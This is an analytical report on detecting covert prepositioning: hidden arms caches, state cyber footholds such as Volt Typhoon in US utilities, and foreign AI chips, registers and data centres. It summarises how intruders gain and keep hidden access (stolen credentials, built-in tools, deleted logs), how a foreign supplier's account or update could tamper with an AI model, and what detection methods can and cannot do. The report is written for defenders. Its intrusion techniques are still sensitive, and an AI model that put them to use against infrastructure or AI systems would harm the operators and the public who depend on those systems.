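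How much a failed search lowers the probability of a hidden supply depends on how good the search was. If a team had only a 10% chance of finding a supply that was there, its failure would leave the probability at about 9%, almost where it began. For the same reason, the 1963 inspections at Georgetown, which found nothing but could be evaded, were weak evidence that nothing was hidden. Repeating a search helps less than it seems to, because a second team with the same equipment may well miss the same false wall.

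Stone and colleagues faced this problem in 2010, when French investigators asked them to map where the wreck of Air France Flight 447 might lie. Ships had already listened for the plane's beacons over a wide area and heard nothing. The analysts multiplied the probability of each spot the ships had covered by 0.23, their estimate of the chance that the ships would have missed the beacons there, and then rescaled the whole map. They also drew a second map that assumed the beacons were dead. In April 2011, searchers found the wreck within a week, in an area the ships had covered. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that they would not have found it if they had treated that area as clear.

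The analysts also allowed for the possibility that the search had failed for unknown reasons. Aircraft and ships had taken almost six days to spot any debris, and Stone and colleagues estimated a 70% chance that most of that effort had been ineffective. A similar allowance makes sense for a cache, because somebody may have warned the people hiding it. If there is a 30% chance that a warning made the search useless, the 3% in the example rises to about 5%.

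The comparison is imperfect because a cache may not exist, whereas the aircraft had certainly crashed within 40 nautical miles of its last known position. Ruling out one place for the aircraft therefore made the others more likely.

### When the hider adapts

A sponsor, unlike a wreck, can react to the search. If it learns that night deliveries attract attention, it will stop making them. Suppose night deliveries then appear at only 10% of true sites instead of 80%. The likelihood ratio drops from 16 to 2, and an analyst still using the old figure will be far too confident.

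Game theorists call this problem an inspection game and have studied it since the early 1960s. The original work is Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. His inspector may examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, presents the problem as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler.

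A small example shows why the inspector should act at random. The inspector can make one inspection over two nights. The smuggler can cross once or stay at home, and sees whether there was an inspection on the first night. The smuggler gains 1 by getting through, loses 1 if caught, and gets 0 by staying at home.

A fixed plan to inspect on the first night fails, because the smuggler waits. Tossing a coin isn't ideal either. The inspector does best by inspecting on the first night with a probability of one in three:

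- A smuggler who crosses on the first night gets through two times in three and is caught one time in three, for an average gain of 1/3.
- A smuggler who waits finds the inspection already used one time in three and crosses safely. Otherwise an inspection is certain and the smuggler stays at home. The average gain is again 1/3.

If the inspector tossed a coin to decide whether to inspect now or later, the smuggler would gain 1/2 on average by waiting. The inspector holds the inspection back more often than not because an unused inspection still deters later smuggling.

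An inspector who picks sites at random need not give each site the same chance of being searched. Suppose there are two warehouses, and a search would find a cache 90% of the time in one and 45% of the time in the other. An inspector who can search only one should choose the warehouse where a cache is harder to find two times in three. The chance of discovery is then 30% in either warehouse, so the hider gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

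The main purpose of inspection is to deter violations. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal scheme as one that induces legal behaviour, and *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) ranks deterrence above quick and certain detection. Whether a given chance of discovery deters a sponsor depends on how much that sponsor would lose if exposed.

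The theory suits arms treaties better than covert prepositioning, because a treaty partner has agreed to inspections and usually declares what there is to inspect, whereas a covert sponsor has declared nothing. Even for treaties, Dresher already allowed for tampering with the items before the inspector draws a sample. The host government can still apply the advice at its own ports and warehouses, unless the faction the sponsor favours runs the customs service.

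### Confirmed and alleged support

Researchers who record foreign support for warring parties also have to judge weak evidence, but they sort claims into categories instead of calculating odds. The Uppsala dataset separates confirmed support from alleged support. According to Meier, coders tried to confirm or refute every claim, and they recorded support as alleged if they found no credible reference but the allegation was widespread and influential. Meier calls alleged support a backup category that needs further research, and the summary versions of the data leave it out.

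The coders excluded an allegation against a rival if it appeared only in state-controlled outlets and no third party had repeated it. Meier doesn't explain this exclusion, but it makes sense under Bayes' rule. A government has a motive to accuse its rival of arming rebels whether or not the charge is true, so the accusation is about as likely in either case and its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A third party that repeats the accusation adds evidence only if it has information of its own, so a foreign newspaper that just relays a state outlet's report adds none.

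*UCDP External Support Project*, an earlier codebook (Croicu, Högbladh and colleagues, 2011), counted unproven claims as alleged support if they had a significant effect on the conflict, and left out claims that had spread little or were clearly outrageous. Both versions therefore favour widely repeated claims. They would probably exclude a well-hidden placement known to one good witness, but might include a popular rumour. The disputed reports about Kurdish groups in Iran would count as alleged support at most.

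If part of a state supplies a warring party and the government probably condones this but publicly denies it, the dataset's coders still record state support, as either confirmed or alleged. This rule suits covert prepositioning, where the sponsor plans to deny its role.

### Unknown base rates and planted signs

The 1% in the first example was invented, and for AI nobody has a real figure to put in its place. The choice matters a great deal, as the same two signs show at different base rates:

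| Share of suspected sites that are real | After one sign | After two independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 97% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 20% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% |

Production figures don't establish how common secret placements are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them and suggests that much of the rest could be traced too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That total roughly limits the size of the largest hidden cluster, but a chip can be missing from public records without anyone having hidden it, let alone placed it abroad for a faction. Until someone documents actual cases, an analyst can estimate how much a sign should change the odds of a secret placement, but not the resulting odds.

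Deception is harder to allow for. A rival may plant evidence to discredit a government, or a sponsor may scatter false signs to waste investigators' time. If somebody has faked both signs at 1% of innocent sites, innocent sites show the pair about 1.25% of the time instead of 0.25%, and the probability after two signs falls from 72% to 34%. If the forger can imitate every kind of sign the analyst looks for, then with a 1% base rate, no number of signs can raise the probability much above 50%.

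Investigators can get past that limit with evidence the forger could not have tampered with. In the Venezuelan case, Belgium's records of its arms shipments to Cuba would have been much harder to fake than an emblem on a rifle. But someone who had obtained genuine Cuban rifles would not have needed to fake the records or the emblem.

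## Network access placed in advance by states

In February 2024 American agencies warned that hackers working for the Chinese state had kept hidden access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt power, water, transport and communications in a future crisis or war. This is the best documented case of a state placing computer access in advance, although the access was for China's own use and not for a local faction.

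Hidden, lasting access of this kind is called a foothold. It leaves fewer physical traces than a cache of rifles because nobody has to ship anything across a border or store and guard it. Investigators depend mostly on computer records of who logged in and what they did, and an intruder with enough control can delete some of those records.

### How intruders gain and keep a foothold

A utility usually has an office network, which carries email, billing and staff accounts, and a control network, which runs the pumps, valves and switches. Engineers call the control network operational technology. An intruder who wants to cut off the water has to reach it, and usually gets there through the office network.

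*PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 warning from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, describes the usual sequence. The hackers first study the organisation and its technical staff. They get in through a flaw in equipment that faces the internet, such as a firewall, and obtain an administrator's password, which they use to copy the database of user accounts. They then work out more passwords from the copy elsewhere, and from then on can log in as employees.

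Keeping the foothold takes little activity. Staff change their passwords, so the hackers return occasionally for the new ones. In one organisation they probably copied the account database from three servers over four years. To use the foothold, they would move into the control network and give commands, for example to interfere with water controls or server room cooling.

The hackers do most of this with programs already on the machines, the same ones that administrators use. Security specialists call this "living off the land". Industrial Cyber's *Global security agencies flag malicious activity of PRC-backed Volt Typhoon group* quotes the agencies as explaining that it works because the activity looks like routine administration, does not trigger security products that react to newly introduced software, and leaves little record under default settings.

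Defenders normally search for indicators of compromise, such as a malicious file or an internet address known from an earlier attack, which serve much the same purpose as serial numbers on rifles. An intruder who uses only Windows' own tools leaves no unusual file to find, and CISA says conventional indicators are "generally lacking". The hackers also deleted selected log entries, and in some cases may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours. However, deleting logs can reveal the intrusion, because administrators rarely clear security logs. CISA therefore advises investigating every instance of log clearing.

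### Volt Typhoon

The group is best known as Volt Typhoon. Private companies helped identify its activity in American infrastructure, and the agencies first described it publicly in NSA's *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land* (2023). By February 2024 they had confirmed break-ins at multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The victims were on the US mainland and in US territories, including Guam, which has major American military bases.

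CISA traced nine months of the hackers' movements through one water utility's network. They reached a server next to the control equipment and looked through its list of saved connections, which included water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. CISA says this potentially gave them access to those sites, but does not report that they used it. In another break-in, they did reach a control system and could have moved to a second.

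The agencies judged "with high confidence" that the purpose was to make disruption possible, mainly because neither the choice of targets nor the hackers' behaviour fit ordinary espionage. Once inside, the hackers did little except explore the network and refresh their passwords. The evidence suggests that the data they took was mostly what they would need to get back in or to operate control equipment. CISA cites industry reports that they took no data, but its own account describes the probable theft of diagrams and documents about that equipment.

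The case of Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts, is an example of how a victim can find out about an intrusion. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, the FBI phoned Nick Lawler of the town's electricity and water department on a Friday in November 2023 and told him that his utility was one of about 200 victims. Lawler suspected a scam, partly because the caller wanted him to click on a link sent to his personal email. He also could not see why anyone would attack a utility that generated no electricity and was not part of the bulk power grid. Federal agents arrived the following Monday.

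The utility had begun installing sensors on its control network a month or two earlier. The sensors apparently had not alerted anyone before the FBI called, but they helped to show where the hackers had been. Their supplier, Dragos, an American company that specialises in securing industrial control systems, says in its case study that the utility had to speed up the installation (Dragos, 2025). Federal officials then wanted to watch the hackers for longer, which left the network exposed for about another month before the utility rebuilt it.

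Accounts differ on how well the utility had protected its control systems. MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*, a summary of a press article, says the hackers went undetected for more than 300 days but that divisions within the network kept them out of the control systems. Lawler said the network was flat, so anyone with an administrator's password could reach all of it. Dragos found office and control traffic mixed together, which supports Lawler's account.

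### Voltzite and the operations reported in 2026

Dragos uses the name Voltzite for a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon. Security companies define such groups from their own evidence, so the two names may not cover exactly the same people. Dragos (2026) reports that in 2025 Voltzite entered American pipeline operations through devices that connect remote equipment to the mobile network. It then moved to the computers engineers use to program the controls, copied configuration files and alarm data, and investigated which conditions would make a process shut down. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if they look serious, but the shutdown research is more specific evidence of purpose than access alone.

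Dragos says Voltzite got some of its access from a second group, Sylvanite, which broke into networks and handed over the footholds. Dragos says its staff came across Sylvanite while responding to incidents at American electricity and water utilities.

Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of its annual report, reports that a group called Pyroxene used data-destroying software against Israeli targets during the fighting of June 2025. Dragos calls this a rapid activation of access placed in advance. It links the group to activity that the US government associates with Iran's Revolutionary Guards. CISA's account of Volt Typhoon describes no comparable attack.

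*Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes the disruption of a different Chinese operation, announced on 26 August 2026. The Justice Department had seized internet domains used by two platforms, QScan and QTRouter. QScan looked for vulnerable networks and devices, while QTRouter hid the Chinese origin of traffic by passing it through hijacked household and office devices, according to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026). The US government says that a private company in Nanjing ran both platforms and that the customers included China's civilian intelligence agency and its armed forces.

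Most of the publicly described break-ins look like spying, although the targets included critical infrastructure. ABP Live's *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Operation Targeting Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve* lists the theft of data from defence contractors, financial institutions and universities in May 2024, and breaches of three Energy Department laboratories that September. Attempts to break into NASA in 2019 and the US Senate in March 2026 failed. A Chinese embassy spokesperson said China opposed all cyberattacks and accused Washington of using the issue to smear China. Uren calls the platforms cyberespionage systems and contrasts them with Volt Typhoon's potential sabotage.

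The operation is still relevant to prepositioning because spies and saboteurs can use the same kind of equipment. Volt Typhoon relied on a similar network of hijacked devices, the KV botnet, which the United States disrupted in December 2023. Uren reports that a sister network has more than doubled in size since then. Seizing the domains cuts hackers off from a tool but does not by itself remove the access they already have to victims' networks.

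*The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, argues that China keeps dormant access to American infrastructure for leverage in peacetime and disruption in war. It says China is also placing malware. That may be true of China's operations overall, but CISA found that Volt Typhoon rarely used malware once inside, so a defender who scanned only for malware could easily miss the group. The report also says that the government and its private partners have limited insight into the scale of Chinese activity, so the known victims may be a small part of the total.

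### Ways of finding a foothold

A baseline is a record of normal activity, such as which machines exchange data and when each administrator logs in. Defenders look for departures from it, for example one user logging in from two distant places within a short time. The method suits control networks because their machines repeat much the same exchanges every day. An engineer at Littleton told Dragos that it was "huge" to see which addresses should or shouldn't be communicating.

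Because intruders' logins are rare, most alarms can be false even with a good baseline of normal activity, the same base-rate problem as with night deliveries at suspected caches. Suppose, with invented figures, that a utility records 50,000 administrator logins a year and 20 are the intruder's. An alarm that catches 90% of the intruder's logins and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will go off about 518 times, and only 18 of those alarms will be real. If the intruder arrived before the utility began recording its baseline, the intruder's activity may also look normal, which is a serious risk when access lasts five years.

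Test results suggest that many operators would miss an intruder who uses built-in tools. In 56% of the penetration tests covered by Dragos, testers attacking a network with the owner's permission used such tools without setting off an alert. Only 46% of Dragos's assessments found adequate monitoring of the control network. The organisations involved had chosen to work with Dragos, so they may not be typical.

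**Searches for dormant access** look for signs of an old break-in. CISA tells defenders to assume that the hackers have been present for a long time, and to check records that computers keep for longer than their security logs. Some of these records can show that someone copied the account database. But if the hackers' only foothold is a valid password kept on their own computers, there may be nothing to find in the victim's network.

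Defenders can remove this kind of access without finding it, which they can't do with a buried cache. CISA advises any organisation that finds a compromise to assume that the hackers have every account, and to reset all passwords. But defenders cannot always be sure that this has worked. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* says that two years after another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, entered American telecommunications networks, the United States still could not be confident that it had removed the group.

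**Equipment inventories** give these searches a baseline. An operator without a list of its devices can't easily recognise one that doesn't belong, or know which ones need security updates. The work can be considerable. Dominion Energy, a large American utility, installed more than 450 sensors across three states to monitor a network of about 16,000 devices (Dragos, 2025). Few small utilities could afford anything similar. Uren notes that the United States has 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve fewer than 10,000 people.

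Sharing information lets one operator's discovery help others. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory Warns of China-Linked Threat Group QTFY Targeting Critical Infrastructure* (2026) passed the warning about the group behind QScan to water utilities within a day. Operators can quickly check their records for a listed address or file. They need descriptions of behaviour to detect intruders who use a system's built-in tools, and these take more skill to apply. Ferren and colleagues want the US government to make major technology providers share information and to put sensors on the systems that control vital infrastructure. Littleton's experience supports both ideas, because the warning came from outside and the sensors then helped to establish what had happened.

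The published times to discovery measure different things:

| Case | Time | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some Volt Typhoon victims | At least 5 years | Hidden access to a victim's network | CISA |
| Littleton | Over 300 days | Time undetected in the network | MITRE |
| KV botnet | About 22 months | First known activity to disruption | Uren |
| Raptor Train, another Chinese botnet | Over 4 years | Formation to disruption | Uren |
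| Ransomware in control networks, 2025 | 42 days on average; 5 days with comprehensive monitoring | Industry average, and time to detect and contain | Dragos |

The ransomware figures are a poor guide to state footholds, because criminals who want payment have to announce themselves. The gap between 5 and 42 days may partly reflect richer or better-run organisations, not just their monitoring. The figures for state footholds exclude undiscovered ones, so the real average could be much longer.

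### Spying or preparation for attack

A state can use the same foothold for spying or sabotage. A hacker with an administrator's password can copy documents for years or quickly shut down equipment, and the break-in may look the same until the equipment shuts down. The FBI agent who phoned Littleton described the case as cyber espionage. Less than three months later, American agencies said that Volt Typhoon was preparing for disruption.

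The agencies based their judgement partly on the choice of targets. A small water utility has few secrets to steal, but disrupting it could matter in a war if it served a military base or a port. FDD (2025), a Washington policy institute, told a congressional committee that American troops and their equipment travel mainly through some 70 civilian airports, 18 commercial ports and 40,000 miles of railway. Attacks on a few of these could delay American forces heading to a conflict. CISA noted that some of Volt Typhoon's smaller victims provided critical services to larger organisations or key locations.

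The hackers may simply have picked easy targets. Littleton had an unpatched firewall, and a group that scans the whole internet for such flaws will find many small utilities. This could explain the first break-in, but it is a less convincing explanation of why the hackers kept returning to some organisations for years.

A harder objection is that armed forces routinely collect information about a rival's infrastructure for contingency plans. Diagrams of a substation would be useful even to a state that would attack only if war broke out, or that only wanted to know how vulnerable its rival was. Target choice is also weak evidence of intent in telecommunications, because both spies and saboteurs have reasons to break into those networks. *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* describes how Salt Typhoon copied conversations and gained the ability to track American intelligence officers. Volt Typhoon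 also broke into communications companies.

Intruders' behaviour is better evidence of their purpose than their choice of targets alone. Someone collecting secrets has little reason to leave most of them untouched, and information about how to shut down a pipeline is mainly useful to someone who wants to cause or prevent a shutdown. Overall, the evidence makes preparation for disruption the most likely explanation for Volt Typhoon. It supports the conclusion that China wanted the option to disrupt, but it is much weaker evidence of whether or when China would use that option.

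### Foreign suppliers of AI systems

These footholds meet only part of the definition of covert prepositioning because, like the hidden Israeli and Ukrainian weapons, they served the sponsor itself. Sylvanite's handovers suggest that footholds can be easy to pass on, and a sponsor could presumably give one to a faction in the same way. But those handovers were between hacking groups, and a ministry or militia would probably need more help.

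The closest parallel in AI is a system from a foreign supplier. If the supplier keeps an administrator account for maintenance, it does not need to break in. In the invented example of the divided government, a neighbour with such an account could lock the defence ministry out of the model or secretly give the interior ministry more access. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a war game about attacks on American transport, included targeting login credentials in the AI systems that help run that transport. This is evidence that planners worry about such attacks, but not that any state has carried one out.

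Baselines and inventories would still help here, although the supplier's logins are authorised. The buyer can record when the supplier connects and what it changes, and compare this with the maintenance contract. A supplier that normally logs in once a month but starts logging in every night during a political crisis would deserve investigation. The inventory should list every account, its holder and the version of the model in use. The buyer can also keep a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code calculated from its contents, and use it to check whether anyone has altered the file between updates.

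Updates are a further risk because they can change a system after the buyer has tested it, and an attacker other than the supplier can send them. Uren's newsletter reports that in late August 2026 an unknown attacker diverted internet traffic meant for the software company Softaculous for almost 33 hours and sent malicious updates to Virtualizor, the company's program for managing web hosting. The Virtualizor team could not tell how many users were affected, because the diverted traffic went only through the attacker's machines. Buyers who keep their own records of updates would have a better chance of finding out whether they were affected.

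A buyer could also test each update on a separate copy before installing it. But this takes time, and delaying security updates leaves known flaws unfixed, like the one in Littleton's firewall. Monitoring logins and updates also will not reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when it arrived.

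## Finding AI chips and data centres placed in another country

AI chips are physical goods, so investigators can look for them much as they would for rifles, using serial numbers, shipping papers and the buildings that house them. These methods work well for large shipments and large data centres, but poorly for a few servers in an ordinary building, which may be all a faction needs to run a model.

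The American company Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips. Researchers often measure computing capacity in units of its H100, a chip released in 2022, even for newer chips or those from other makers.

### Registers and custody records

A chip register would list each chip's serial number, its owner and the site where it is installed. A custody record would name every company that has held the chip since it left the factory. With both, an inspector can do a stock count. Suppose a factory ships 1,000 chips. Customers have installed 940, a distributor still has 40, and recyclers have certified that they destroyed 15. The other five are missing, and the last company to hold them has to explain why.

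Such a register is still a proposal. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight plans for international AI agreements, and seven of them include one. A register would be practical to start because few companies make the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The paper therefore considers it feasible to follow every new chip from the factory to an approved data centre. However, it assesses only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which could easily be decisive.

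Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry through public sources, currently has the nearest thing to a register. In its count, mentioned earlier, 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips have known owners. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. However, it has identified the facilities that house only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total. It was looking for large sites, so a wider search would find more.

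Most tracking schemes are designed to stop buyers from moving chips against the exporting country's wishes. They are less suited to detecting covert prepositioning, because the sponsor may be the exporting country itself or may have lawfully bought a large stock. In either case, its paperwork can be in order until it secretly sends a few servers abroad. A register helps only if it covers the sponsor's own chips and someone outside the sponsor's government can check it.

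### Recent smuggling cases

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and its prosecutors have brought a series of smuggling cases. These cases are the best evidence of how well custody records work when someone is trying to defeat them, although none is known to involve covert prepositioning. The chips allegedly went to Chinese buyers for their own use, not to a foreign faction.

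The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes the indictment of Greg Lui, who owned a small computer company near Los Angeles. FBI and Commerce Department investigators built the case with federal prosecutors, and officers arrested him on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that he gave manufacturers false papers naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, to which the servers could then be exported without a US licence, and had freight companies send them on to China. The newspaper describes the buyer as the Chinese government, while NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* refers only to buyers in China, and no court has tested either account.

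According to the indictment, Lui bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, and a packing list recorded their shipment to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China. A custody record that ended with the first delivery would have looked complete. Investigators needed the later email and bank records showing that two Malaysian shipping firms had sent Lui's company more than $176 million in 2024.

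Records also depend on the people who keep them. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over the alleged sale of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Chinese customers. The accused include employees of the server maker Super Micro and a senior Nvidia manager, whom prosecutors called the "central figure". China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says this was the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. In the United States, a co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty to charges of diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips.

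The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how long such cases can take. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the US Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited the company with Singaporean officials in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. When the government published this timeline in November 2026, it announced no charges against the company. Senator Maria Cantwell has accused the department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings.

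BusinessToday's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the same government statement cites 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. As with the arms caches, this count cannot give a detection rate. The delays before arrest are more useful. Prosecutors date Lui's main shipments to 2023 and 2024, about two years before his arrest. A faction could receive a placement, use it and win or lose its struggle in that time.

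### Checking a declared stock by random inspection

An inspector can check whether a stock of chips is still in place by examining a random sample. Suppose a company declares a very large stock and 1% of the chips are missing. The chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing.

The total size of the stock hardly affects this result, provided that it is much larger than the sample. Three hundred checks work about as well for a million chips as for a hundred thousand. The share that is missing matters far more:

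| Share of chips missing | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

Sampling therefore works well for detecting large diversions but not small ones. If 16 chips are missing from a stock of a million, an inspector who checks 300 has about a 0.5% chance of finding one missing, and would need to check about 171,000 to have a 95% chance.

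The chance of finding missing chips also depends on how the inspector draws the sample. Servers commonly hold eight chips each, so an inspector could check about 300 chips by opening 38 servers. However, anyone who diverts chips will probably take whole servers. In that case the inspector has made only 38 independent checks, and the chance of finding a 1% gap falls to roughly 32%. Broken chips can cause false alarms, because operators throw some away and without disposal records the inspector can't tell a scrapped chip from a smuggled one.

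The timing of inspections also has to be unpredictable, for the same reason that the customs inspector in the inspection game should not announce which night he will inspect. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that a bill before Congress calls only for "periodic" audits, which would give a company time to move things before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, and "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, but the objection is reasonable because the bill could easily have required them.

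Even perfect sampling covers only what somebody has declared. It can show that chips have left a known data centre, but not where they went, and it cannot detect a server that was never declared.

### Location from signal delay

Signals take time to travel, so a trusted server can work out roughly where an internet-connected chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. In optical fibre, light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 kilometres.

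The reply time gives a maximum distance to the chip. Cables take detours and equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually closer than that limit. An operator can make the chip look farther away by slowing the reply, but nobody can make a signal travel faster than light. Using several servers in different places narrows the area, because the chip has to be within the maximum distance from each one.

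This works only if the reply comes from the chip itself and not from another machine nearer to the server. Newer chips can prove their identity by signing messages with a secret key, a process called attestation. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia supports this only on its two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which excludes the H100. According to the same report, well-resourced adversaries might still make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

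Voltgrid News also reports, at third hand, an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is plausible because 20 miles of fibre adds only about a third of a millisecond to a round trip, a difference that small network delays can mask.

This accuracy is enough for most export controls. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore could come from a chip in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but not from one in China. The method is much less useful in a dispute within one country. In the invented example of the divided government, the interior and defence ministries would probably be in the same capital, and the method might not distinguish between their buildings.

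A location check also cannot show who is using a chip. A data centre in a permitted country can rent its chips to users anywhere, and unauthorised officials can use a chip installed in the right ministry. Finding out what declared computers are running requires different methods.

If a faction keeps its servers disconnected from the internet, their chips will not respond to the check. When chips that should respond according to the register fail to do so, that is a reason to investigate, although power cuts, repairs and retirement also stop chips from responding.

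### US law and Nvidia's software

In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a chip-location law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, said the aim was to tag chips "so we can tell what country" they go to.

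Descriptions of the bill differ on how strict it is. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, relaying a congressional press release, says it requires location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says it does not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and that the commerce secretary can waive some rules. The text that a House committee approved in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, explains the difference. It requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but lets Commerce choose among several kinds, including on-site audits. Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

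According to ZDNet Korea, Commerce would also have to write rules within a year for reporting unapproved chip movements and changes of end user. This less prominent provision may matter more for custody records, because it would cover the period after the first delivery, when the alleged diversion in the Lui case took place.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the company put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

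Then, on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free, already covers more than 100,000 chips and will supplement visits to customers' sites. That number of chips is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch's count, although the two figures may not cover the same products.

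According to Nvidia, the data centre's operator installs the software on its servers, and the software sends information about the chips to a cloud service. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software estimates location from this data and from signal delay. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) lists three compatible generations of chips, starting with the one that includes the H100. The list does not include the older A100, which Lui also allegedly exported. The software was optional when Nvidia first presented it, and the company said its chips contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

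A tool that the operator installs helps honest companies prove compliance. It would do little to stop a sponsor, because a faction hiding servers from its rivals would have no reason to install it. Nvidia's requirement to install the tool also may not cover a ministry, which is not a neocloud (a company that rents out AI computing power). Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or which chips it covers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has disclosed no penalties for refusing.

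A separate Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers companies that use restricted chips remotely instead of importing them. It also requires licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries if they meet reporting requirements. One part of the rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in export law. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, far more than a small deployment for a faction would use.

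### Finding the building

If the records fail, investigators can look for the data centre itself. Cooling is usually the best clue. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and at a large site the equipment that removes it is hard to miss from above. *How to Catch a GPU* sets out how this clue fades as the site gets smaller:

| H100s or equivalent | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Why it does or doesn't stand out |
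|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | The chips fit in about 2,000 m², and only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same kind |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | 43% of US commercial buildings have it, and the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

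The paper concludes that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts. Its evidence is a single open analysis, in which an automatic classifier recognised every facility above that size and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Four sites are too few to set a firm lower limit, and intelligence agencies may do better. The limit also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. The paper says that if a state conceals it, investigators cannot rule out a facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

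Infrared images add only a little when looking for small sites. The Landsat 8 satellite's thermal images have a resolution of 100 metres, too coarse to separate one modest building from its neighbours, and clouds block the view. A newer commercial satellite, HotSat-2, can distinguish details of 3.5 metres by day or night, so an analyst might notice an unusually warm roof, but other buildings, such as bakeries and laundries, also have warm roofs.

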